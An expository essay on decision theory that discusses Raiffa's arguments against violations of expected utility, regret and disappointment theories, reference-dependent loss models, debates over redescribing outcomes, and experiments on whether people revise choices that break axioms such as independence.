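Some people answered that the $3,000 had attracted them because it involved no risk, but that once it depended on an earlier chance, they were gambling anyway and might as well try for the $4,000. Raiffa found this strange but admitted it was common. He asked whether the choice should vary with the probability of reaching it. He also told students that one of them, picked at random, would be offered Problem 3 the next day, and asked them to think about what they would choose. Afterwards he asked whether the number of students in the draw had made a difference, and most said it had not occurred to them.

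The argument assumes that only the final probabilities matter, that a plan should match what the person would do on reaching the choice, and that what they do then should not depend on how likely they were to reach it. The students' answers support the third assumption but do not show that a person must accept the other two. Someone might plan to try for the $4,000 and then, on reaching the choice, want the $3,000. Like Rubinstein's gambler with a last chance to cancel, this person can lose money by paying first to make a plan and then to abandon it. That is a reason to want plans and choices to agree, but it does not show which should change.

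Raiffa admitted that his arguments often failed. They dazzled the students, and perhaps confused them, but many remained unconvinced and would have chosen the same way again. Across all the problems, he reported that some people decided their choices did not suit their deeper feelings and reversed them, while others only became uncomfortable. In other cases, he concluded that the people were right and that either the theory was wrong or he had applied it too crudely. He gave no figures for these groups, so his paper does not show how often such questioning works.

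Raiffa made another painful admission about the Harvard Business School students he and his colleagues trained, or "indoctrinated", in utility theory. He believed they would answer Kahneman and Tversky's problems consistently in the course where they had learned the theory. But he suspected they would make the usual inconsistent choices if the problems were slightly disguised and presented in a marketing or finance course. He blamed overly mechanical teaching. Such relapses are evidence of inattention or forgetting, so they have less bearing on whether the theory is right than the disagreement of the students who followed the argument to the end.

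Raiffa found his clearest case for therapy in Problems 7 and 8. Most people preferred a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 to a 45 per cent chance of 6,000, but preferred a 0.1 per cent chance of 6,000 to a 0.2 per cent chance of 3,000. Without what the options have in common, both problems amount to a choice between $3,000 for certain and an even chance of $6,000 or nothing. Raiffa would not have been surprised if most people in Problem 8 still chose the larger prize after it fell to $5,000, or after the chance of the smaller prize rose to 0.3 per cent, when it would be half as large but three times as likely.

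Raiffa thought people make this choice because they feel that they can win only if Providence means to reward them, in which case they may as well get $6,000. He considered this reasoning mystical and told people not to jump to conclusions about small probabilities. Unlike in the case of regret, he did not look for a fuller description of the outcome that might justify the choice.

### The trapped miners

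Raiffa had more sympathy for people's answers about losses. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the prizes in Problems 3 and 4 into losses, 92 per cent of respondents preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. But 58 per cent preferred a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, as it does the original pair.

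Raiffa asked people to imagine that they had already lost the $3,000, and whether they would then risk another $1,000 for a 20 per cent chance of getting the $3,000 back. This bet loses $200 on average, and he thought many people would have second thoughts about it. Others would have reasons to accept. A loss of $3,000 might already put a new car out of reach, so that losing another $1,000 would matter little, or either loss might be equally embarrassing to explain to a spouse. These reasons support the first majority choice but count against the second, because if a $4,000 loss is hardly worse than a $3,000 loss, people should also prefer the 20 per cent chance of the larger loss to the 25 per cent chance of the smaller.

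He then replaced the money with lives. Three trapped miners will certainly die unless a fourth attempts a rescue, which has an 80 per cent chance of killing all four and a 20 per cent chance of saving them all. An attempt raises the expected number of deaths from 3 to 3.2, yet many people would feel that someone has to try. If the three instead have only a 25 per cent chance of dying, and an attempt would reduce this to 20 per cent but expose the rescuer to the same 20 per cent risk, many people would wait and hope.

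Raiffa's explanation is that whoever decides must answer for the result. When the miners face certain death, doing nothing leaves a strong sense of guilt, whereas a failed attempt at least shows that someone tried. When the miners will probably survive anyway, a failed attempt seems to have sacrificed a fourth life needlessly, and even a successful one earns limited credit because the three might have survived without it.

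Simple arithmetic shows what these feelings must be like for both choices to be consistent. Suppose the decision maker minimises expected deaths but also feels guilt, as bad as g more deaths, if the miners die without a rescue attempt.

- If the miners face certain death, an attempt costs 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and doing nothing costs 3 + g. The attempt is better if g is more than 0.2.
- If they have a 25 per cent chance of dying, an attempt costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and doing nothing costs 0.25 × (3 + g). Doing nothing is better if g is less than 0.2.

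So guilt alone cannot justify both choices, however strong it is. Now add blame, as bad as b further deaths, for losing a rescuer whom the miners might not have needed. This blame arises only in the second case, where it raises the expected loss from an attempt to 0.8 + 0.2b. If g and b are both 0.5, the decision maker attempts the rescue in the first case (an expected loss of 3.2, against 3.5 for waiting) and waits in the second (0.875, against 0.9 for an attempt).

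A fuller description can remove an inconsistency only if outcomes that looked identical in the two problems come with different feelings. If the feeling is the same in both, including it changes the outcome's utility but leaves the inconsistency. Raiffa applied this to the money problems as well. Escaping a loss after rejecting a sure loss of $3,000 may feel very different from escaping one that was unlikely all along. If it does, the two majority choices do not conflict.

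Raiffa thought his proposal could be hard to apply because decision makers may resist including their own fear of blame in an analysis, since a courageous official is not supposed to think about blame.

### The kibitzer

Raiffa's general rule for describing outcomes starts from ordinary business practice. A competent analyst comparing marketing plans considers cash, but also puts a value on how each plan might reduce the firm's goodwill or change its market share. The same rule applies when a decision maker has a kibitzer, an onlooker who keeps commenting. This might be a business partner, a spouse or a righteous friend who will keep reminding the decision maker how things turned out. The remarks are a real consequence of the decision, so the decision maker should adjust the value of the money to account for them.

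The kibitzer may also be inside the decision maker's own head. When people choose, they know that they may later feel regret, guilt, envy or elation, and they cannot decide not to. Raiffa saw no reason to treat this internal commentary differently from an external kibitzer's, and remarked that the external kibitzer is sometimes easier to get rid of. *A Prescriptive Model of AverseProne Risk Attitudes* groups Raiffa's kibitzer with other proposals to include psychological effects in the description of financial outcomes. One of these, from Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Richard Meyer in 1977, would add an attribute to explain why people seek risk when they face losses.

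Raiffa put two limits on the rule. First, feelings can get out of hand, and a person may then need help controlling them rather than an analysis that accommodates them. Second, the rule suits advisers better than scientists, because an adviser can ask the client which feelings matter and how much the client would pay to be rid of them. A researcher who can add regret, envy or guilt at will can explain almost any choice after the event but predict very little.

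The adviser's advantage depends on the client's answers, though. A client who would pay only $50 to escape regret but refuses the gamble in Problem 1 gives two inconsistent answers. Raiffa trusts the price more than the refusal. But the client named the price when asked about a miraculous cure for regret, and refused when asked about an ordinary gamble, so the price is not obviously the better guide to what the client feels.

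### Correcting probabilities, hesitating over utilities

In a chapter written four years later, Raiffa, David Bell and Amos Tversky distinguish more explicitly between errors and concerns. If people's probability judgements are incoherent, the theorists will not change their theory to fit: "let the subjects shape up!" For example, people may wrongly judge a nuclear war that begins with a terrorist act to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, because mentioning terrorists helps them imagine it.

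Bell and colleagues suggest that incoherent answers about utility may result from bad thinking, an unsuitable method of analysis, or an analyst who has left out too much of reality, but they do not say how to tell which. There is good reason to treat beliefs and utilities differently, because an analyst can check a belief about dice or disease against how often things happen but has no comparable record for checking how much someone minds regret.

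Raiffa had learned to question people mainly by asking them for probabilities. In 2002 he recalled that, around 1960, he and his colleagues had collected judgements from design engineers and marketing specialists at companies such as DuPont and Ford. They warned these experts to expect contradictions in their answers, asked each question in more than one way, and confronted the contradictions openly. The ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it only about a third of the time. Such judgements could eventually be checked against the true figures, but when Raiffa questioned students about gambles, the only evidence of success was that they changed their minds.

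Bell and colleagues give a case in which an error about probability could become a legitimate concern. The public may care more about reducing a cancer risk from 4 to 2 per cent than from 18 to 14 per cent, because the first change halves the risk, although the second prevents twice as many cases. If people's anxiety also falls by half, the relief is real even though it rests on a misperception, and an analyst might have to count it.

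Decision weights do not fit either side of the division. They do not measure belief, so there is no false estimate to correct, as there is in the conjunction fallacy. There may also be no extra feeling to add to the outcome. In his advice about small probabilities, Raiffa treats anyone who overweights them as confused. He may often be right, but the claim needs an argument about how probabilities should affect choices, and evidence that people misjudge dice is not such an argument.

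### Two theories or one?

Raiffa's proposal keeps an ordinary utility function, defined over richer outcomes, rather than converting prospect theory's value function into one. It attributes the departures from expected utility that prospect theory describes either to outcomes the analyst has described too thinly or to errors the chooser should correct. If a person prefers $400 reached through a gain to $400 reached through a loss, the analyst may include that difference in the outcome, provided that the person still cares about it after thinking it over. Otherwise the analyst should discourage the preference. Prospect theory helps the analyst see where to ask questions, but its formulas are not used in the final calculation.

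It is difficult to decide what belongs on each side. In the same conference volume, the philosopher Douglas MacLean objects to Raiffa's way of redescribing problems. He uses a Russian roulette example from a paper by David Lewis, who credited it to Allan Gibbard. Many people would pay far more to remove both bullets from a six-shooter that contains two, and so be safe, than to remove one bullet from a six-shooter that contains four. Under expected utility theory, they should pay the same amount in both cases if money is worth nothing to them once they are dead, because each removal multiplies their chance of survival by 1.5. Removing one bullet of four raises the chance from 1/3 to 1/2, and removing two of two raises it from 2/3 to 1.

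One can combine the two problems into one, in the style of Raiffa's urn. Someone fires two guns at you in turn. The first contains either three bullets or none, and you cannot change this. The second contains two, and you decide what you would pay to remove them if you survive the first. Your overall chances match those in the four-bullet problem if the first gun contains three bullets, and those in the two-bullet problem if it contains none. It seems the contents of the first gun should not affect what you pay.

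MacLean is unconvinced because the player can act to remove the risk altogether in only one of the problems. This does not change the chances of survival, but it can affect how people explain their decisions, whether others hold them responsible and, when less than life is at stake, how they feel afterwards. He thinks the real dispute is over what counts as redescribing a problem and what counts as changing it, so it begs the question to assume that two descriptions are equivalent whenever the probabilities and prizes match.

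Raiffa could accept much of this, because the kibitzer gives him a way to count blame and responsibility as parts of the outcome. But this reply makes the urn less persuasive. If feelings can make two problems with the same probabilities and prizes different, an analyst cannot show that a person erred just by showing that the probabilities and prizes match. The analyst must first show that the person is not entitled to any feeling that distinguishes the two problems. Bell and colleagues ask what criteria should decide which feelings to admit, but leave the question open.

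Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage reasoned soundly when he changed his mind, because he started from preferences he found in himself and used a rule that seemed right to him. But he had to consult his own taste about the first 11 tickets, and his old preference then had to fade when he compared it with the new one. An outsider could not tell from either step that the old preference was the mistaken one. Similarly, someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x must change at least one choice to be consistent, but an outsider cannot tell which from the inconsistency alone. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that cases like Savage's do not entitle economists to identify and correct other people's errors.

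Raiffa is less open to this criticism than a government that redesigns people's options without asking them, because he argues with the chooser in person and admits that the chooser is sometimes right. But calling the conversation "therapy" presumes that the chooser should usually revise the choice to fit the axiom. This matters most for a student who follows every step of the two-stage argument, would pay nothing to avoid regret, and still prefers the certain $3,000 in Problem 3 and the chance of $4,000 in Problem 4. Either the student has not yet seen the mistake or has a settled preference that expected utility cannot represent, and asking the same questions again will not reveal which.

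## Regret, blame and felt loss as part of the outcome

Raiffa let the client decide which feelings counted and what each was worth. Other theorists wrote formulas for regret, the embarrassment of losing and the pain of getting less than expected. With a formula, one can check whether a feeling could produce the choices that prospect theory describes, and whether someone who acts on that feeling still obeys the axioms.

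### Regret theory

David Bell published one version of regret theory in 1982, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another the same year. Bell's paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, explores the possibility that expected utility theory only appears to fail because money does not fully describe an outcome. Some people will give up money to avoid regret.

In Loomes and Sugden's version, options A and B pay a and b in a given state of the world, such as the draw of a red ball. Let c(a) be the utility that a would have if it simply arrived, without any choice. Someone who chose A over B then has a total utility of

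c(a) + R(c(a) − c(b)).

R is negative if B would have paid more (regret) and positive if B would have paid less (rejoicing). Someone who chose B has c(b) + R(c(b) − c(a)). Subtracting this from the first total gives A's advantage in that state, which depends only on the difference d = c(a) − c(b):

Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

The person multiplies the advantage in each state by the state's probability, adds up the results and chooses A if the sum is positive. If Q is a straight line, the theory reduces to expected utility. Loomes and Sugden assumed that Q grows more than in proportion to d, so that one large difference outweighs two differences half its size.

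This assumption can produce cycles. Suppose that someone draws one of three balls, each equally likely.

| Option | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose c equals the number of dollars, with Q(10) = 12 and Q(20) = 30. B pays $10 more than A on red and on white, but A pays $20 more on blue. A's advantage is therefore (30 − 12 − 12)/3 = 2, and the person chooses A. By the same arithmetic, the person chooses B over C and C over A. Under expected utility theory the three options are equally good, because each offers an equal chance of $10, $20 or $30. Someone with these preferences is open to a money pump, because starting with B, they would pay to swap it for A, then A for C, then C for B.

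Loomes and Sugden did not think such cycles irrational, because they saw choosing A and rejecting B as different from choosing A and rejecting C, so the three preferences need not be transitive. That is a fair account of the feelings, but the person can still be exploited by the money pump. Their view also means that A has no utility of its own, only a utility relative to whatever the person turned down. Regret theory therefore explains choices without supplying the single utility function that a reconciliation needs.

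### Tickets that equalise regret

Regret theory has trouble explaining the Allais choices, even though they are the usual reason for mentioning regret. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that the theory compares two options state by state. If both options depend on the same draw of a ball, a ball that pays the same under either contributes Q(0) = 0 to the comparison. Under the theory, as for Savage and Raiffa, the chooser should therefore ignore such balls. Loomes and Sugden obtained the Allais pattern only by assuming that each option depends on a separate draw.

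Tversky and Kahneman used this fact to test whether regret causes the pattern. They began with a version of Problems 3 and 4 that had smaller prizes, in which a random one in ten participants played for real money. Of 77 people, 78 per cent preferred $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $45. When the chances were a quarter as large, 58 per cent of 81 people preferred a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. Tversky and Kahneman call this reversal the certainty effect.

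With separate draws, regret theory can explain the reversal. Suppose that Q(15) = 1, Q(30) = 5 and Q(45) = 12.

- In the first problem, the sure $30 is ahead by $30 one time in five, which counts for 0.2 × 5 = 1. The gamble is ahead by $15 the rest of the time, which counts for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The person takes the $30.
- In the second problem, the $45 option wins alone with probability 0.15, and both win with probability 0.05. This counts for 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.85. The $30 option wins alone with probability 0.2, which counts for 1. The person goes for the $45.

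Tversky and Kahneman then repeated the problems with a bag of 100 numbered tickets. In the second problem, tickets 1 to 20 won the $45 and tickets 1 to 25 won the $30. The $45 option therefore paid $15 more on tickets 1 to 20, and the $30 option paid $30 more on tickets 21 to 25. These chances, 20% and 5%, are a quarter of those in the first problem, so regret theory predicts the same choice in both, whatever the shape of Q.

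The certainty effect was equally strong with the tickets, and so was the difference between the one-stage problem and a two-stage version like Raiffa's, in which people again tend to choose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman gave no percentages for the ticket experiment, so it is hard to tell how well it rules out a small effect of regret. They concluded that these choices come mainly from decision weights and framing, but allowed that regret matters in other decisions. They also noted that the $300/$500 pair counts against regret theory, because both versions have the same regret structure.

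The numbered tickets serve the same purpose as the stripe on Raiffa's losing ball. Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that most people would still choose differently in the two problems even if they felt the same regret in both.

Disappointment is harder to rule out. It comes from comparing a result with what the same option might have paid, so nesting the tickets does not equalise it. Baccelli and Mongin illustrate this with Allais's original amounts. In the first problem, the gamble offers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million francs, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, averaging 139 million. In the second, the gamble offers a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and otherwise pays nothing, averaging 50 million. Winning nothing therefore falls 139 million short of the average in the first problem and 50 million short in the second, and a sufficiently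 cautious person who dislikes falling short will make Allais's choices.

But disappointment makes the value of a losing ball depend on what the other balls would have paid, which the independence axiom forbids when outcomes are sums of money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that disappointment produces the Allais choices by violating the axiom, and that regret is consistent with the axiom but doesn't produce those choices. One could still treat the two results as different outcomes, "nothing, 139 million short" and "nothing, 50 million short", but the axiom would then hold only because it no longer applied to the pair of problems.

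### A reward for winning and a penalty for losing

Harvey (1986), in *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes*, used a simpler feeling that doesn't depend on the rejected option. Building on Raiffa's kibitzer, Harvey assumed that any gain brings a fixed reward ρ, perhaps pride or a better reputation, and that any loss brings a fixed penalty π. Both are measured in dollars. If u is the person's utility function without these feelings, the utility of a gain or loss x becomes

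w(x) = u(x + ρ) if x is a gain,

w(x) = u(x − π) if x is a loss,

and w(0) = u(0). The size of the gain or loss makes no difference to ρ or π. This might suit an executive whose superiors judge a project crudely by whether it made or lost money.

Harvey applied the model to a pair of choices that Tversky and Kahneman gave to 150 students. In one, 84 per cent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750.

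A person who is mildly risk averse, to the same degree at every level of wealth, might value a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000 at $245. Without regret or other feelings about the outcome, this person takes the gamble over a sure $240. The losing gamble, a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, is the winning one with $1,000 subtracted from each result, so the person values it at −$755 and prefers a sure loss of $750. Both choices are the opposite of the majority's, but in each case the person values the two options only $5 apart.

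Small feelings are enough to reverse them.

1. The sure $240 always brings the reward, while the gamble brings it one time in four. Taking the sure sum therefore secures an extra three quarters of the reward. If ρ is $7, that is worth about $5.25, which is more than the $5 difference.
2. The sure loss always brings the penalty, while the gamble brings it three times in four. Gambling avoids a quarter of the penalty. If π is $21, that is also worth about $5.25.

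These figures ignore the person's slight risk aversion. With an exponential utility function, the exact thresholds are about $6.60 and $20.80.

At any one level of wealth, w is an ordinary utility function, so the person obeys all four axioms. But w violates the final-wealth convention, because its jump at zero moves whenever wealth changes. If people treat the bonus as already theirs, Harvey's model can also produce the $300/$500 reversal, which regret cannot.

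Harvey's model differs from prospect theory when every result is a loss. Suppose someone must choose between a sure loss of $750 and an even chance of losing $500 or $1,000. Both options incur the penalty, so Harvey's risk-averse person takes the sure loss, while a person with an S-shaped value function gambles. Harvey used the model's testable implications to answer Tversky's complaint that adding psychological variables is ad hoc. The answer is fair for this model, because ρ and π cannot vary from problem to problem to fit the data.

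Another difficulty is that most of the students chose a combination that was worse than one they rejected. They made both choices at once, and 73 per cent combined the sure $240 with the losing gamble. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The rejected combination gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When other respondents saw the two combinations written out, all of them chose the better one.

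Harvey replies that it is too strict to require that separate choices never add up to a dominated combination. An expected utility maximiser can meet this requirement for both sums of money and percentage changes in an investment only if they are risk-neutral. This argument defends people who make the choices on separate occasions, but it works less well for students who knew about both decisions and could have added them up.

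The feelings might still justify the majority's two choices if each decision brings its own pride or embarrassment. In Harvey's example, this adds about $5.25 to the value of each choice, or $10.50 together, slightly more than the $10 they give up. If people feel proud or embarrassed only about the net result, giving up the $10 brings no emotional benefit, because both combinations have the same chances of a win and a loss. An adviser would need to ask which is true before accepting the choices.

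### Loss measured from expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 model, in which recent expectations set the reference point, also makes felt loss a part of utility. Its formula adds two terms. If c is what a person gets and r is what the person expected, then

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The first term, consumption utility, is what the outcome is worth in itself. The second, gain-loss utility, comes from comparing the outcome with the expectation, and μ is steeper for losses than for gains. If the expectation was uncertain, the person compares the outcome with each result that seemed possible and averages the comparisons, weighting each by the probability of that result.

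One example is a coin toss that pays $200 or costs $100. Let m equal the number of dollars, and suppose that a felt gain adds its face value and a felt loss subtracts 3.5 times its face value. A $100 loss then subtracts 100 + 350 = 450 in all, and a $100 gain adds 100 + 100 = 200, so the ratio of loss to gain is the familiar 2.25.

Suppose first that the person expected to refuse, so r = 0. Refusing is worth 0. Accepting is worth

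0.5 × (200 + 200) − 0.5 × (100 + 350) = −25,

so the person refuses.

Now suppose that the person had been planning to accept. Refusing at the last moment leaves the person with nothing, which feels like a loss compared with winning $200 and like a gain compared with losing $100. It is worth 0.5 × (−700) + 0.5 × 100 = −300. Accepting gives $50 on average. But half the comparisons are between a win and a loss, $300 apart, so there is a quarter chance of feeling a $300 gain and a quarter chance of feeling a $300 loss. The total is

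50 + 0.25 × 300 − 0.25 × 1,050 = −137.5.

That is bad, but better than −300, so the person accepts.

The same person therefore refuses the bet if they expected to refuse it and accepts it if they expected to accept it. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan that a person would carry out if they expected to a personal equilibrium. This bet has two, and Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the better one, which is to refuse. For any fixed expectation, the person maximises expected utility. But the utility function changes with the expectation, so choices made under different expectations may be inconsistent with each other.

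Bleichrodt (2006), in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*, separates the two sources of value in a related way. The value of an outcome x judged from a reference outcome r is

U(x, r) = F(u(x) − u(r)).

Bleichrodt suggests reading u, which does not depend on the reference point, as the normative part of utility. F contains the psychological part, including loss aversion. When the expectation is certain, Kőszegi and Rabin's formula predicts the same choices as a formula of this kind, because subtracting m(r) from every option leaves z + μ(z), where z = m(c) − m(r).

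Choices can reveal u separately from F. If a person finds moving from one outcome to a better one as attractive as moving between two other outcomes, the two moves must involve equal differences in u, because F gives equal differences the same value. Bleichrodt derives the formula from conditions on preference. The main condition is that such improvements add up consistently. If getting A instead of B is as attractive as getting D instead of E, and getting B instead of C is as attractive as getting E instead of G, then getting A instead of C must be as attractive as getting D instead of G.

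The mathematics shows that choices split into two parts, but it cannot show that one part is a distortion. It therefore does not establish what a reconciliation needs, a descriptive function with a normative one inside it. An adviser could still measure both parts and recommend whatever maximises the expected value of u alone, which in the coin toss, where u is just money, would mean accepting. But that advice would assume that the pain of loss is a distortion, and Kőszegi and Rabin count much the same pain as something the person really experiences. Bleichrodt also leaves decision weights out of the model, so the split does not address the Allais choices.

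A further complication arises if people use one of the available options as their reference point. Bleichrodt describes a patient whose current treatment gives 10 more years of life if the patient has disease A and 15 if it is disease B. One new treatment gives 8 or 12 years, and another gives 10 or 9. The patient will always stay with the current treatment, so no choice can reveal which of the new ones the patient prefers from that reference point. Anyone who recognises only preferences that choices reveal must give up completeness, the first of the four axioms.

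### Can a richer description excuse any choice?

Some redescriptions of outcomes are plainly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who takes the middle-sized piece when offered three pieces of cake, but takes the smallest when the largest is gone. These choices are inconsistent if an outcome is just a piece of cake, but not if it includes good manners, because both times the guest avoids taking the largest piece on offer.

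The same method could excuse anyone's choices. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can say that having A after rejecting B is a different outcome from having A after rejecting C, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. Baccelli and Mongin quote Tversky's 1975 warning that without constraints on the description "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". They also quote Raiffa, who in 1968 described the regret explanation of Allais's choices without endorsing it and complained that, under this explanation, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

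By 1984 Raiffa thought that counting regret as part of the outcome was worth its drawbacks when giving advice, because an adviser can ask clients how much they value avoiding regret instead of inferring it from their choices. This answers the normative half of Tversky's charge only if what clients say about their feelings is independent of their choices, but a client who notices a conflict can always put a higher value on avoiding regret.

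In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes are distinct if and only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other because of some difference between them. Winning $10 on a red ball and winning $10 on a white ball are the same outcome for anyone with no reason to care about the colour. The guest may distinguish taking a piece when it is the largest from taking the same piece when a larger one is available, because it is reasonable to care about manners. This restriction gives the axioms content again, since someone who treats outcomes differently for no good reason violates them.

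How much Broome's rule excludes depends on what makes a preference rational, and Baccelli and Mongin distinguish two meanings. If a preference is rational whenever it fits the person's other preferences, the rule excludes very little. If it must also be justified in itself, applying the rule requires a theory of which desires are reasonable, which decision theorists have mostly avoided supplying. The rule also does not settle the Allais case, because it seems reasonable to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it.

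The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects Broome's rule altogether. Under that rule, x and y must have the same utility if reason requires indifference between them, so someone who prefers x anyway and would pay to get it violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks this person is acting sensibly on an unreasonable desire, and should be criticised for the desire rather than for paying.

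Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, and regards the dispute as largely verbal. Economists want a utility function for material goods that predicts behaviour, while many philosophers want a general account of how to pursue one's goals. The reply is persuasive about the person who prefers x. But it leaves expected utility theory with no grounds for criticising Raiffa's students, who could always describe their choices as goals. Any criticism would have to come from a separate account of which goals are worth having, much as it does for Broome.

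James Dreier, another philosopher, makes an objection that supports Raiffa's position. He argues that a feeling can make a person's choices consistent only if the person actually has that feeling, so someone has to find out what the person cares about. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this approach to Broome's but doubt that a simple question will settle hard cases. A person may say that they would have regretted the gamble without having a view on whether "nothing with regret" is a separate outcome, or on how much it should count.

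If outcomes include regret, they must also include every regret. Baccelli and Mongin object that the usual redescription of Allais's problem mentions only the regret of the gambler who wins nothing. Someone who takes the certain 100 million francs will regret it if one of the ten balls that would have paid 500 million is drawn. In Raiffa's version, the person who keeps the $2,400 misses an extra $100 on 33 balls out of 100. These regrets favour the gamble, so leaving them out overstates how well regret justifies the cautious choice.

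### Feelings that fade

Even a real feeling that the client would pay to avoid may not last. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and received $3,000 feels a loss only until expectations adjust, but will have the use of the $3,000 long afterwards. A bad evening is worse than a good one, so a passing feeling deserves some weight, but only as much as one evening deserves. The strength of the client's fear at the moment of choice is a poor measure of that weight.

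Someone who refuses the coin toss gives up $50 on average to avoid a 50% chance of feeling a loss. That works out to $100 for each bad evening avoided, and the person also misses just as many good evenings. Refusing the same toss on 100 separate days costs $5,000 on average, while someone who accepted every time would end up poorer overall in only about one in 2,300 such series. After seeing these figures, some people might still refuse, but others would find that they had been treating a short disappointment as permanent.

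Practice may weaken the feelings too. Harvey cites a 1981 study by Dickson in which risk managers, who constantly deal with possible losses, were considerably more cautious about losses than other managers. Experience may have made a sure loss easier for them to accept, but cautious people may also be more likely to become risk managers.

Blame raises a different problem, because the person who fears it is often choosing for others. Harvey admits that the feelings in the model are unflattering. An individual may risk a larger loss rather than admit to a small one, and an official may put reputation ahead of the organisation. Harvey therefore suggests that the analyst prepare one analysis with the reward and penalty and one without. If they recommend different options, the client can see how much money the feelings cost. In the example, taking the sure $240 costs $10 on average. An investor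 may think avoiding embarrassment is worth that much, but a manager who makes the same choice is spending the firm's money.

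## Preference or mistake: what people do when shown their inconsistencies

Raiffa questioned students about their choices but did not record how many changed their minds. That number matters because if people take back a choice once they see that it breaks an axiom they accept, the choice looks like an error. Expected utility theory can remain the normative standard however often people make that error. In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed using people's own second thoughts to judge whether their choices are rational. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researcher shows people an axiom and how their choices conflict with it. People who then revise their choices have judged the original ones irrational, while those who persist have judged them rational.

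### Arguments for and against the axiom

Paul Slovic and Tversky ran the best-known early test in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's two problems with imaginary money. Those who had broken the independence axiom then read an argument, like Savage's, for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for choosing as Allais recommended. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

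Herweg and colleagues note that that sample was small and that two economists, Humphrey and Kruse, have since confirmed the finding with real payments. Humphrey and Kruse's experiment had 147 participants, recruited through the University of Osnabrück. They displayed each option as a row of 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person chose, so participants could easily see the part that Savage thought irrelevant.

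At first, 60 of the 147 people broke the axiom, split about evenly between Allais's pair of choices and the opposite pair. After each person had read one argument, 61 broke it, but 50 of them now made Allais's choices. The total hardly changed because people switched in both directions. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 started following the axiom, and of the 87 who read Allais's, 33 stopped. Altogether, 44 per cent switched. Deference to the experimenter probably does not explain this, because Kruse found in a later test that people were as likely to switch when they read both arguments.

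Humphrey and Kruse concluded that violating the axiom can be reasonable, pointing out that 31 people switched from following the axiom to Allais's choices and only 16 switched the other way. But more people read Allais's argument than Savage's. At most 42 people made Allais's choices at the start, so Savage's argument persuaded at least 38 per cent of them, while Allais's persuaded 36 per cent of its readers. Neither argument was clearly more persuasive. People gave up the opposite violation more readily, and at least 59 per cent of those who began with it ended up following the axiom. Nobody has offered a good reason for that pair of choices, so it may well have been a mistake.

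### Letting people choose their own rules

People may feel pressured to agree with an argument from an experimenter. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) avoided this by asking people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages.

1. They saw rules drawn as pictures, with coloured circles for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, six were the opposites of those axioms, and six were meaningless.
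2. They answered 33 lottery questions, which the experimenters had picked because earlier participants had often broken the axioms on them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Decisions at every stage could determine a participant's payment. On average, 85 per cent of people adopted each axiom and 11 per cent adopted its opposite. But people who had adopted an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

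Three of the six axioms were transitivity, dominance and independence. The fourth, "irrelevant alternatives", requires that a person who picks an option from a set of three still picks it when one of the other two is removed. Consistency requires making the same choice when the same pair of options comes up again. Branch independence requires that when two options share a part, replacing that part with something else in both options does not change the choice. The table shows what people did about their conflicts. A few made changes that left them still in conflict or did not fit any column.

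| Axiom | Adopted the axiom | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

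Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Their conclusion is convincing for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but much less so for independence, where people corrected only a third of their violations. Independence is the axiom that matters most in the dispute between expected utility and prospect theory.

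People can leave a conflict unresolved without rejecting the axiom. Dominance was the most popular of the six axioms, and it is hard to believe that people who adopted it knowingly preferred the worse lottery in half of their conflicts. Some may not have understood the conflict, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 for declining a rule, they left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved but 65 per cent of their last.

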